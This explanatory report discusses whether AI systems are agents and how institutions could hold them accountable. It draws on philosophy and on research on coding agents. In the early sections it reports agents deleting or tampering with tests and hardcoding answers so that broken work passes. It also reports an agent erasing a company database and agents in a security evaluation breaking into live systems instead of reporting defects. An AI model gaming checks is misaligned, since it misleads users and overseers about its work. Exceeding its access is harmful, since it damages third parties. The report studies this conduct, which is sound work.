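# The agency of AI systems and how human institutions might constrain it

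## What do people mean by an AI agent, and by holding one accountable?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with software tools, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step approval from a person. AI agents write and repair computer programs, search the web, buy tickets and deal with customers. Outside computing, philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or used, and they disagree about what that capacity requires. Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of someone else. Both of these older uses carry assumptions about who should answer for an action that goes wrong, and it is not obvious how many of them still hold when the agent is software.

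A programming mishap shows the difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a programmer's complaint about an AI assistant that had run into failing unit tests. A unit test is a few lines of code that run part of a program on a known input and check the output, so a failing test normally points to a fault in the program. Instead of fixing the fault, the assistant, in the programmer's words, "just casually deleted my test file". No tests failed after that, so on a very literal reading the assistant had dealt with the failing tests, but the program was as broken as before.

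### How an AI agent works

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, proposed a definition for engineers: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model itself only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model its instructions (the user's request, plus standing directions from whoever provides the product) and a list of tools, such as tools for opening a file, changing a file and running tests. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The growing record of earlier steps works as short-term memory. Memory that outlasts the task usually needs further tools for storing notes and finding them again. The loop ends when it meets a stopping condition.

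This scheme explains how the test file came to be deleted. The model reads the request and calls for a test run, and the harness returns an error message. The model calls for a change to the program and another run, and the same error comes back. Eventually the model outputs a command to delete the test file. The harness runs the command, the next test run shows no failures, and the agent reports that it has finished. Unless someone has built in a check on what the user wanted, the loop contains only the information in the instructions and the test results.

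Zhong and colleagues studied such mishaps in an experiment. They altered the tests in standard collections of programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In their simplest example, the agent must write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test requires 7 not to count as prime. A correct program fails this test, so any program that passes must violate the description, perhaps with an extra line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 7. The instructions told agents to put the description first, but GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, still passed many of the impossible tasks. On those drawn from real software projects, it passed 76 per cent when the researchers had changed a single expected value, and 54 per cent when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. Giving the agent a way to stop and flag the task for a human reduced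 the latter rate from 54 per cent to 9. The same option reduced the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Those were 2025 models, but the behaviour has persisted. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight newer models nine programming problems with defective tests. In 23.6 per cent of runs, the agents wrote the expected answers straight into the program or tampered with the tests. They hardly ever did so on nine comparison problems with sound tests. Gomez had screened out six other models because they rarely misbehaved, so 23.6 per cent is not an industry average. A written policy against these practices, combined with a tool for reporting suspect tests to an independent authority, cut the rate to 5.3 per cent, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. A one-sentence warning in the instructions cut it only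 to 16.9 per cent. Because nine problems is a small sample, Gomez treats the wider generalisation as suggestive.

Broken tests may not be the whole explanation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation from November, found that leading coding agents also took shortcuts on tasks that were hard but not broken, by searching a project's version history for the later change that might contain the solution. The behaviour also extends beyond benchmarks. Gomez describes an internal security evaluation at OpenAI in which some tasks were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the defects, the agents looked for workarounds and combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

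How much of this a person sees along the way depends on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it operates without direct human control. Autonomy is partly a setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve each action by default but can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Across Anthropic's wider traffic, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, although Claude itself made that classification and the data end in early 2026. The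 same model can therefore have much autonomy for one user and little for another, though its agency, if it has any, presumably does not change with the setting.

### Three senses of "agent"

Engineers define an agent broadly, as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has some claim to be called an agent, while software that recognises handwritten digits does not, because it only classifies. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and acting without outside control, each of which a system can have to varying degrees. Willison's "tools in a loop" is a special case of the engineers' definition, which the coding agent clearly meets.

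Philosophers usually also require an agent to act for reasons, or towards goals of its own. One sign of such action is persistence, since goal-directed behaviour adapts to obstacles. In *AI & Agency*, a collection of short essays by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), the philosopher Jon Bowen contrasts a dropped object, which stops when it hits the ground, with a human being, who can fetch a shovel and keep going down. By that sign alone, deleting the test file counts in favour of agency, since the agent met an obstacle and found another way to a clean test run. But the goal came from the user. Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly set the end goals of AI systems, and the systems then form sub-goals and plans. Willison goes further, saying that humans form their own goals and intentions while AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". Theories of agency differ on whether a goal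 supplied by someone else is enough, and whether acting for reasons requires beliefs, desires or consciousness.

In law, an agent is someone whom a principal has authorised to act on the principal's behalf, such as a purchasing manager whose signature commits the company to pay. The scope of that authority is what matters, and the agent's own goals matter mainly when they interfere with the principal's. Whether a computer program can be an agent in this sense, or is only an instrument through which the principal acts, is a question of legal doctrine.

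None of these senses implies the others. An engineer would call the vacuum cleaner an agent, but no lawyer would say that it represents its owner. A burglar acts for reasons but without anyone's authority. Switching between senses in an argument causes mistakes, as when someone moves from "the vendor sells it as an agent" to "it acted on its own account" and then to "so the vendor is not to blame". These mistakes are easier to spot if we also name the roles of the people and companies around the system. In the coding case, the developer is the company that built the model, the deployer is the company that put the coding product into service, and the operator is the programmer running this particular instance. If the programmer works for a firm, the firm is the principal, because the work is done for it. One company can fill several of these roles.

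### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The word "agent" matters in these debates because people attach responsibility to agents. Osonde Osoba, an information scientist writing in the collection by Newman and colleagues, argues that the concept of agency is useful because it lets people assign responsibility and liability to entities that can change their conduct in response to outside influence. But "responsible" has several meanings in everyday speech, and an AI agent may be responsible in some of these senses but not others.

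Someone is morally responsible for an act or its outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Accountability is a social relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and the law can impose this duty on people who have done nothing blameworthy.

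A case from April 2026 helps distinguish liability, accountability and blame. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds and then issued an apology. Suppose that the database held customers' bookings and that the company had taken every sensible precaution. The company might still owe its customers compensation under their contracts, which would make it liable without being morally at fault. Its director would be accountable, and would have to explain to those customers what happened despite never having touched the system. Perhaps nobody would be to blame. If an engineer had knowingly given an untested agent unrestricted access to the only copy of the data, the engineer would be to blame, but the company would still owe any compensation.

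The apology fits none of these places comfortably. It has the form of an account, but accountability also needs someone who can impose a consequence, and it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for the agent. Willison makes this point with a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which "a computer can never be held accountable" and should therefore never make a management decision. Willison adds that putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. Both points are about accountability, and neither settles whether a machine could ever deserve blame or whether the law might one day make it pay from assets held in its own name.

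Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that somebody should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. The first version of the story, with the careful company, may be an example, or the company may just have had bad luck.

### Institutions, and what they would have to hold

People rely on institutions as well as on one another's good character. Institutions are lasting sets of rules, roles and sanctions that organise conduct, where a sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule. If a human contractor had deleted the tests and declared the job done, several institutions could have responded. The client could sue for breach of contract under the law. The contractor's firm could dismiss the contractor or assign a supervisor to the next job. Other clients could take their business elsewhere, a market penalty that requires no official decision. In licensed professions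 such as medicine, a disciplinary body could withdraw the licence. Colleagues could enforce social norms through contempt and gossip alone. All of these sanctions work because the contractor has money, a job, a reputation or standing among peers, and wants to keep it.

By late 2026 AI agents could carry out long pieces of work alone, especially where a computer could check the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent should complete with a given reliability. METR's evidence was updated on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models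 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work also appears to be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with company data on real use, and at 80 per cent reliability the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Adoption is growing nonetheless, and Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

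One question about AI agents is whether they are agents in more than the engineer's sense, that is, whether they act for reasons or merely behave in ways that are convenient to describe that way. A separate question is whether human institutions can keep them within bounds. We can answer the second without settling the first. Courts fine companies without deciding whether a company has a mind, and the law restrains dogs through their owners. But the questions are connected, because a threat of dismissal or a fine works only on something that changes its conduct to avoid the loss, and a written rule works only on something that can follow it. Gomez's agents largely followed a written policy once they also had somewhere to report the problem, which is some evidence that AI agents can follow rules but no evidence that they have anything to lose.

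## What would make an AI system an agent?

A falling branch and a vandal can both break a window, but only the vandal acts. Theories of agency are meant to explain this difference, and they give different answers about whether a coding agent acts when it deletes a test file. The older theories set a threshold, so anything that meets certain conditions is an agent and everything else is not. More recently, several philosophers who work on AI have preferred to describe degrees and kinds of agency, partly because the proposed thresholds give extreme results. The best-known threshold may exclude all existing software, while those in some engineering textbooks include thermostats.

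### Acting for a reason

The best-known threshold for agency goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), who tied agency to intentional action and intentional action to reasons. For Anscombe, people act intentionally when it makes sense to ask them "Why?" and to expect a reason in reply, such as "to let some air in". Davidson added that the reason must also cause the action. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) sets out a version in which an event is an action only if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021) gives the example of someone who takes coffee from the cupboard because they want a cup and believe there is coffee in it.

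The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. Suppose a waiter wants to go home early and believes that dropping a tray would persuade the manager to allow it. The thought makes the waiter so nervous that the tray slips. A desire and a belief caused the fall, but the waiter did not drop the tray intentionally.

The coding agent's desire would be for a test run without failures, and its belief would be that deleting the file will produce one. The agent may mention both in the text it writes as it works. But the theory is about the states that cause the command, and the agent can write about a goal without having any such state.

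Longin concluded in 2020 that no AI system had the beliefs and desires required for agency. Beliefs and desires are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality, and Longin distinguished intentionality that arises within a system from intentionality that people give it. A map is about a city only because people drew it and read it that way, and Longin held that the same is true of the symbols inside a computer. This argument is persuasive for expert systems, whose symbols and rules programmers write by hand, but less so for neural networks, where any representations arise through training and nobody assigns them a meaning. Longin granted that such systems develop their own representations but still thought they could not have genuine intentional states, and did not say what evidence would show otherwise.

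*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, divides its title question into two more tractable ones. The first is whether a language model has internal representations, which the paper examines under several rival theories of representation. The second is whether it has dispositions to act. Researchers can learn more about the second question from an agent with tools than from a chatbot, because they can vary the agent's circumstances and watch what it does to files.

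Some philosophers require more than this. Himma, quoted in Symons and Abumusab's *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024), argued in 2009 that agency presupposes consciousness. If he is right, the coding agent probably isn't an agent, since Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences. They add, however, that science understands very little about experience.

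The standard theory also does not easily account for creatures that most people would call agents. Symons and Abumusab mention dolphins, bonobos and human infants, and Longin observes that adults do much of what they do automatically. According to Pacherie's *Agency* (2026), philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

### The intentional stance

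Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to predict a system's behaviour without examining its inner workings. One assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it wants, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. A system whose behaviour people can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (quoted in Popa). In the usual example, someone who has never seen a chess program's code can foresee many of its moves by assuming that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) contrasts the chess program with a pocket calculator, whose output nobody predicts any better by saying that it wants to get its sums right.

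The coding agent passes Dennett's test easily, and the experiment by Zhong and colleagues helps to identify what it wants. On ordinary tasks, "it wants to write the program described" and "it wants the tests to pass" lead to the same predictions. When the tests contradicted the description, the predictions differed, and GPT-5 mostly behaved as if it wanted the tests to pass. But it did this far less often when it could flag the task for a human instead, which a desire to pass the tests does not explain alone. Perhaps it wanted to finish in some acceptable way.

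An observer can keep refining the attribution like this for a long time. This is a weakness of the approach, because almost any behaviour can look rational if the observer has enough freedom in choosing the goal. Dung replies that the patterns in behaviour are objective, and that the stance only helps people see them. That seems right for the contradictory tests, where one attribution predicted the results and the other didn't. The reply is less helpful when two attributions fit everything observed so far.

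### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also left out mental states, but they gave explicit criteria. In their 2004 account, summarised by Popa and by Symons and Abumusab, an agent is interactive (it and its environment affect each other), autonomous (it can operate without an outside influence driving it) and adaptable (it changes how it responds based on earlier interactions). A system meets these criteria only relative to a level of abstraction, a choice of which observable features to consider. Floridi gives the example of wine, where a buyer considers features suited to buying, such as the maker, vintage and price, and a taster considers others suited to tasting.

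Whether the coding agent adapts depends on the level at which it is observed. At the level of a session's commands, files and error messages, it adapts, because it tries one repair, reads the result and tries another. An observer of the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, would normally see no change. Deborah Johnson, whose criticism Popa discusses, objected in 2006 that the level at which humans and machines look alike omits a central fact, that people designed the machine to perform a function in a social setting.

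In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi went further and claimed that engineers had "liberated agency from intelligence", since language models act successfully without understanding anything. Van Lier disagreed in a reply that year, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, arguing that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only together with a person, who had to find the right prompt, check the answer and ask for corrections. On this view, the person and ChatGPT acted together, so the agency still involved human intelligence.

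That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it fits today's coding agents less well. They can complete tasks that take a person days, and they check their own work between steps by running tests. Someone still writes the request, and often the tests, and may review the result. But the user no longer has to supply every correction, so there is less reason to say that only the user and the software together can act. This does little to support Floridi's idea of agency without intelligence, however, because software that can take over the user's checking and correcting is a poor example of it, unless one insists that intelligence requires a kind of understanding that software cannot have.

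van Lier also objected to the breadth of Floridi's notion of an agent. Floridi and Sanders start from the idea that an agent brings about some change in its environment, and they accept that in this respect a person is no different from an earthquake. But then "agent" adds nothing to "cause". The objection works against their starting definition, though hardly against the three criteria, since an earthquake does not learn from the previous one.

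Van Lier instead adopts the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal must eat, but when, by which route and how fast are up to the animal. Its nature and surroundings limit its options, and van Lier adds that its personal history does too. People who know an agent's style can therefore predict roughly, but not exactly, what it will do. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a term borrowed from Husserl.

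Van Lier left open whether language models qualify, including whether they can choose not to respond. The evidence on this is now somewhat better, because some agents do stop and flag a task for a human when they can. Their behaviour also varies within limits, since models usually pick their words partly at random. But random variation is not control. If a robot rolled dice to choose between two routes, its behaviour would also vary within limits, but few people would say the route was up to the robot. Applying the criterion to software would require a way to distinguish what the system settles from what merely varies inside it.

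### Degrees and kinds of agency

Longin thinks that all the threshold accounts fail because they put a robotic vacuum cleaner and a far more capable system in the same class, whether as agents or as non-agents. Longin instead proposes a scale, with Davidson's theory at the top and the minimal agency of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) at the bottom. To have minimal agency, a system must be distinct from its environment, actively regulate its exchanges with that environment, and do so according to some goal or norm. A living cell meets these conditions, and Longin thinks that AI systems do too.

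Longin proposes a minimal theory of mind for the middle of the scale. Psychologists developed this idea to explain how young children and apes succeed at some tasks that seem to require knowledge of other people's beliefs. Without any concept of belief, a creature with this ability can recognise which goal a movement serves, keep track of which objects another individual has come across and where, and expect that individual to act as if the objects were still there. Longin found no system that qualified in 2020. The evidence on language models since then is mixed. Chai and Railton cite some studies that detect such abilities in large models and others that attribute the results to spurious correlations. It is also unclear why this ability should mark a degree of agency, since a solitary animal that never needed to track anyone else's knowledge could still be good at getting what it wants.

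Symons and Abumusab add that agency comes in kinds as well as degrees. A self-driving car may have a good deal of agency on a motorway, less in a busy city centre, and very little in situations that depend on local custom, such as how far onto the pavement a car may go to let an ambulance through. They argue that chatbots are minimal agents in the social domain because these systems take part in conversations, influence the people they talk to, and regulate their replies by built-in rules. The chatbot Sparrow, for example, had 23 such rules.

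Symons and Abumusab rely on the three conditions for minimal agency, but their case that chatbots meet these conditions is less clear than they suggest. In Longin's exposition, a system's distinctness must not depend on an outside observer, and its norms must come from the system itself. Symons and Abumusab treat a chatbot as distinct because a conversation has distinguishable partners, but that depends at least partly on how people see the conversation. And Sparrow's norms are rules that its developers wrote. Barandiaran and colleagues were sceptical about applying their own conditions to artificial systems. Symons and Abumusab could loosen the conditions, but then they would need some other reason to call the result agency. They do not want to rely on users' impressions, an approach the next section discusses.

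### Five dimensions, and what has changed since 2023

Dung offers the most detailed of the graded accounts, with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimum, attributing goals helps to predict the system, as in Dennett's account. At a high level, the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly, instead of repeating what has worked before.
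- **Autonomy.** Dung uses the word for the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at a high level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without another person's mediation.
- **Planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, and has learned that some outcomes are worth having only as means to others.
- **Acting for reasons.** It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them.

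The other four dimensions all require some goal-directedness, because a robot that moved at random would have nothing to be effective at. Those four can vary independently, so many systems can't be ranked by agency. System A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts its day without instructions and a coding agent plans long pieces of work, so neither is more of an agent than the other. None of the dimensions presupposes consciousness. Dung defends this choice by arguing that judgements about agency would otherwise become as contestable as judgements about consciousness. Dung also thinks the profile may help clarify whether some AI systems could be moral patients, but takes no position on whether they could.

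In 2023, Dung judged that ChatGPT had a goal in the minimal sense, predicting text accurately, but lacked even minimal autonomy and efficacy because it waited for a prompt and could only produce text. Dung limited this judgment to models without added tools. AI agents now normally have such tools, and the greatest change is in their efficacy. Dung reserves the highest level of efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without human monitoring, and rates action in a virtual world, such as a videogame, as low. That ranking seems odd for software that can erase a company's database. Agency also varies with the setting, at least in efficacy, which depends partly on permissions. A programmer who turns off step-by-step approval, for example, gives the same model more efficacy.

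Autonomy in Dung's sense has changed less. A timer or an incoming message can now start an agent, but a person has to set this up. The model does most of its learning before anyone uses it, although an agent can use notes from earlier sessions. Chai and Railton also report progress on methods that let agents adapt while they work.

If METR's time horizons are a good measure of planning, AI systems have become much better at it. However, an agent could finish a long task by solving one small problem after another without looking far ahead.

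It is harder to say whether the coding agent acts out of something like habit. Psychologists test for habit in animals with outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the rat stops pressing before it can learn from further presses that the lever no longer yields anything it wants. If it stops, the value of the food was guiding it. The nearest thing for coding agents may be Gomez's one-sentence warning, which in effect meant that passing tests by improper means was worth nothing. The warning reduced the practice only modestly. That looks more like habit than a calculation of value, but Gomez did not design the warning for this purpose, and the agents may have given it little weight.

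It is least clear whether AI systems act for reasons. Dung would accept a system's explicit reasoning as a clue, together with methods for tracking what it represents internally. Symons and Abumusab warn that chatbots can discuss their reasons afterwards but arguably lack the architecture to reflect on them. The apology from the agent that wiped a company's database could be an example. It is evidence that the system can produce an account of what it did, but it doesn't establish whether anything in that account led to the deletion.

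### Humans, companies and AI agents compared

Chai and Railton describe seven capacities that overlap with Dung's dimensions, but they stress that the capacities work together: a system that can represent its surroundings, form expectations and notice when these fail can learn from what it does. This is enough to distinguish a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, from a grain of sand that the current carries along the same path. In their paper, updated in July 2026, they class coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor as digital agents, which perceive and act entirely within software, and consider them among the most commercially mature.

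The first difference Chai and Railton draw between people and most AI agents so far is that people form and revise their ultimate aims as well as their plans, which makes them more adaptable than a creature with fixed aims would be. People also learn largely by acting among other people, with bodies and emotions, and they inherit social dispositions from natural selection, whereas an AI model starts from nothing and learns first from data that people have produced. Chai and Railton think that AI models' ability to reason about hypothetical cases is still relatively shallow, and they say that chatbots lack a unified self. AI systems are easier to study than people in one respect, since researchers can probe a neural network in ways that they cannot probe a human mind.

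On this view, an AI system's lack of a self does not rule out agency, because companies lack one too. A company pursues goals that are not simply those of its members, and it can outlive all of them. But a company has bodies, such as a board, that decide what it will do when its departments disagree. This raises the question of what resolves such conflicts in an AI agent.

### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025) raises roughly this question in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*. Shea starts from a difference between two ways of attributing goals. Someone who follows Dennett attributes goals from patterns in behaviour. Behaviour that kept undoing itself would show no pattern, so a system must be somewhat coherent to be attributed goals this way. A realist, who holds that goals are actual representations inside the system, identifies them one at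 a time. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, call this ascribing representations piecemeal. This method allows a system to have many real goals that defeat one another.

A system that pursued several goals without a fairly stable way of trading them off would be a poor agent, however clever it was at pursuing any one of them. In an April 2026 summary, Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. A guest who gave up food for respect at one moment and respect for food at the next might end up with neither. This danger grows as systems become better at pursuing many different goals. Shea therefore wants realists to count mechanisms for consistency and unity of purpose as a further dimension of agency. People are often incoherent, so agency can require only a certain degree of coherence.

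The coding agent's deletion of the test file defeats the user's purpose, but it is not in itself a failure of unity, because it fits well with wanting a clean test run. A better test would be a task lasting several days, in which speed and caution conflict repeatedly. If the agent backed up its files before one risky change but not before an equally risky one, for no reason that an observer could find, it would lack the unity Shea requires. It is also unclear what to count as the agent. The same model may work for two rival firms at once, and its efforts for one may undermine its efforts for the other. This is serious incoherence if the agent is the model, but ordinary competition if each run is a separate agent. Van Lier had already asked whether the agent is the software alone or the software with its hardware or environment, and none of the other accounts gives a definite answer for systems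 that exist in thousands of copies.

The table applies each account to a coding agent of late 2026. Chai and Railton discuss such agents by name, and the verdicts listed for them are their own. This report inferred the other verdicts from the accounts.

| Account | Is the coding agent an agent? | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory (Anscombe, Davidson) | Not established; no, if agency requires consciousness | Internal states that amount to beliefs and desires and cause its commands |
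| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Yes | A simpler description that predicts its behaviour just as well |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes at the level of the session, no at the level of the fixed parameters | Parameters that change as it works |
| van Lier | Open | A sign that the system settles what it does, beyond random variation |
| Longin | Yes at the minimal level, uncertain in the middle | Reliable tracking of what others have and have not seen |
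| Dung | Yes, with an uneven profile | Starting work unprompted, or revising its reasons, would raise the profile |
| Symons and Abumusab | Yes within software work and conversation | Inability to adjust to the norms of that domain |
| Shea | To a degree that nobody has yet established | Stable or unstable trade-offs between goals over a long task |
| Chai and Railton | Yes, with end goals mostly from outside | Forming its own end goals would bring it closer to human agency |

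### Are the goals only borrowed?

A common objection to counting AI systems as agents is that their goals belong to someone else. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) hold that current AI systems lack genuine agency, in part because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Popa develops a related argument with the example of an app that monitors mental health. The app may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and it may adopt the sub-goal of getting a user to contact a helpline. But it does these things to improve mental health, which is its designers' aim, whereas no designer gave animals their striving to survive. Popa concludes that AI systems have at most a minimal agency that depends on human goals, and that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own.

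Where a goal comes from, however, is a separate question from whose goal it is. Human appetites come from evolution, and many human ambitions come from parents. A purchasing manager who spends the day pursuing the firm's goals is still an agent. Dung therefore wants an account of agency to be neutral about where goals come from, partly because an account that excluded AI systems from the start could not describe how they differ from one another. An opponent need not accept this reason, since it is one of convenience, but the human examples independently show that an outside origin is not enough to disqualify a goal.

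"Pre-programmed" also poorly describes how current systems come to behave as they do. Chai and Railton point out that the underlying models learn from large amounts of data through fairly general algorithms, without explicit rules. Developers choose what to reward in training, but the result can surprise them. When agents satisfied Zhong and colleagues' altered tests against their instructions, whatever goal led them to do so did not come from the user, and the developers are unlikely to have wanted it. But a goal that nobody intended is not necessarily the agent's own, because it may be only a by-product of training.

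The remaining objection concerns the manager's relation to the goal. The manager took the job for a reason, can come to think that the firm is pursuing the wrong things, and can resign. Formosa and colleagues also list critical self-reflection among the things that AI systems lack, which seems to be the better argument. An agent that flags an impossible task and stops has a small part of the manager's ability to question and reject goals. An agent that revised its end goals in response to reasons, and then acted on the new ones, would have much more of that ability, even if someone else had set its first goals.

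### Do loose criteria admit thermostats?

The opposite worry is that AI systems qualify as agents too easily. A textbook by Poole and Mackworth, which Symons and Abumusab quote, lists thermostats among agents, along with worms, dogs and countries. If a thermostat is an agent, calling a coding agent one as well is not very informative.

Defenders of graded accounts can include the thermostat and give it a very low score, as Chai and Railton do with motion-sensitive light switches. Dung tries to draw a line between agents and non-agents, but the line is blurred. Dung's account excludes the calculator because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A thermostat does keep seeking a certain temperature, despite cold nights and open windows. But Dung also requires that a system aim for the state in many different kinds of situation, which may exclude the thermostat, depending on how one counts kinds.

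Extra conditions help only if chosen carefully. Floridi and Sanders' adaptability condition excludes an ordinary thermostat but includes one that learns when the household gets up. Requiring a system to generate its own norms excludes both thermostats, because the owner sets the temperature, but it may also exclude the coding agent, whose goal also comes from someone else. Anyone who excludes the thermostat for this reason has to explain why the coding agent still counts as an agent.

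A thermostat and a coding agent differ more clearly in the means they can use. A thermostat connected to a broken boiler keeps signalling for heat. A coding agent whose repair fails reads the error message and tries something else, and it can make many such attempts in a row, including some that its user would never have thought of or allowed. This difference is large, but it is still one of degree. Setting a threshold would require choosing how many alternative routes a system must be able to find before it counts as an agent, and any number seems arbitrary.

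## Is agency a property of the system or a status people give it?

On the accounts above, agency is a property of the system itself, found in its inner states or its behaviour. Many sociologists and anthropologists instead hold relational accounts, on which agency depends on how people and things relate to one another. In the strongest versions, an agent is whatever people treat as one. When a programming team complains that its coding agent "had no right" to delete a test file, the team is treating the software as something that can have rights and overstep them, and on these versions that treatment makes the software an agent. Dennett also gave observers a role, but only as predictors of the system's behaviour.

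### From door closers to licences

The French sociologist Bruno Latour had the broadest account of agency. In 2005 he objected that if action is limited to deliberate human conduct, objects such as hammers and door closers cannot act. Timaite and Castelle (2025) quote this objection in *Agents without Agency* and summarise his alternative, in which an actor is anything that makes a difference. A door closer is an actor because without it people would have to shut the door themselves. The coding agent is also an actor, but so are the test file and the error message. Latour would have accepted this, because he wanted sociologists to find out what makes a difference in each case instead of assuming that only humans can. *Reassembling Agency* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI in science, and uses "agencing" as a verb for the way scientists debate and arrange what they and their machines each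 do.

An account this broad does little to help anyone decide who should answer for a deleted file. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans could draw attention away from human power and accountability. In *Human–machine autonomies*, which is about autonomous weapons, Weber and Suchman (2016) try to avoid this problem by treating agency as an effect of how people talk about machines and how they organize the work. Both can join humans and machines together or mark them as separate. Suchman often quotes the theorist Karen Barad, for whom agency is "not an attribute, but the ongoing reconfiguring of the world". On this view, what counts as the machine's own action changes when people reorganize the work or describe it differently.

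*Crossing the line*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, describes an American test of an experimental anti-ship missile. A bomber launched the missile, and pilots steered it at first. Halfway to its destination it cut contact with them, then selected one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous and said humans were sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of such weapons, called it artificial intelligence outside human control. They disagreed mainly about where the human part of the action ended, not about what the missile had done. Weber and Suchman, whose essay the post excerpts, think that people settle such boundaries in practice, and that they must keep defining human responsibility in law and politics even where human and machine action are hard to separate.

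*The Matrix of AI Agency* (Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski, 2024) turns the relational idea into a research programme. It describes agency as a licence to act that people grant an entity through social practices and continue to monitor. On this view, sociologists should ask when people start to treat AI systems as agents, and how they tell agents from non-agents. In an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, cited by Timaite and Castelle, some participants regarded ChatGPT as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

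The "matrix" sorts entities by the abilities people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. For example, two firms might attribute the same skill to the same coding agent, but one lets it change live software and the other only lets it suggest changes. The agent would have more power in the first firm, and so a different kind of licence. Anicker and colleagues also hold that not every entity can grant agency, so the power of those granting it matters too. A chief executive's decision to let agents approve refunds counts for more than a customer's opinion that they should not.

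### What AI researchers put into their definitions

Timaite and Castelle, two social scientists at the University of Warwick, studied what AI researchers had meant by agency since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited works closely. They followed citations from each work back to the sources of its definition and forward to later papers that used it. They then selected a few definitions as exemplary, including some from robotics and other neighbouring fields.

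The grid used to compare the definitions is based on the work of the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency along two dimensions. Flexibility is the capacity to determine behaviour and its outcomes. Accountability concerns how others interpret that behaviour and respond to it. Each dimension has three elements. The grid also records whether a definition places agency in an individual or distributes it among several people and things. The last column of the table shows the results for the six definitions from the 1990s.

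| Element | Meaning | What it would involve for a coding agent | 1990s definitions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (flexibility) | Determining whether some behaviour occurs | Running the command that deletes a file, or not | 6 of 6 |
| Composition (flexibility) | Designing behaviour to accomplish something | Combining edits and test runs into a repair | 6 of 6 |
| Anticipation (flexibility) | Foreseeing how others will react | Expecting the programmer to object | 1 of 6 |
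| Evaluation (accountability) | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons on demand | Answering for the missing file | 0 of 6 |
| Entitlement (accountability) | Having a right to act, which the agent or others can invoke | Being allowed to change the tests | 0 of 6 |
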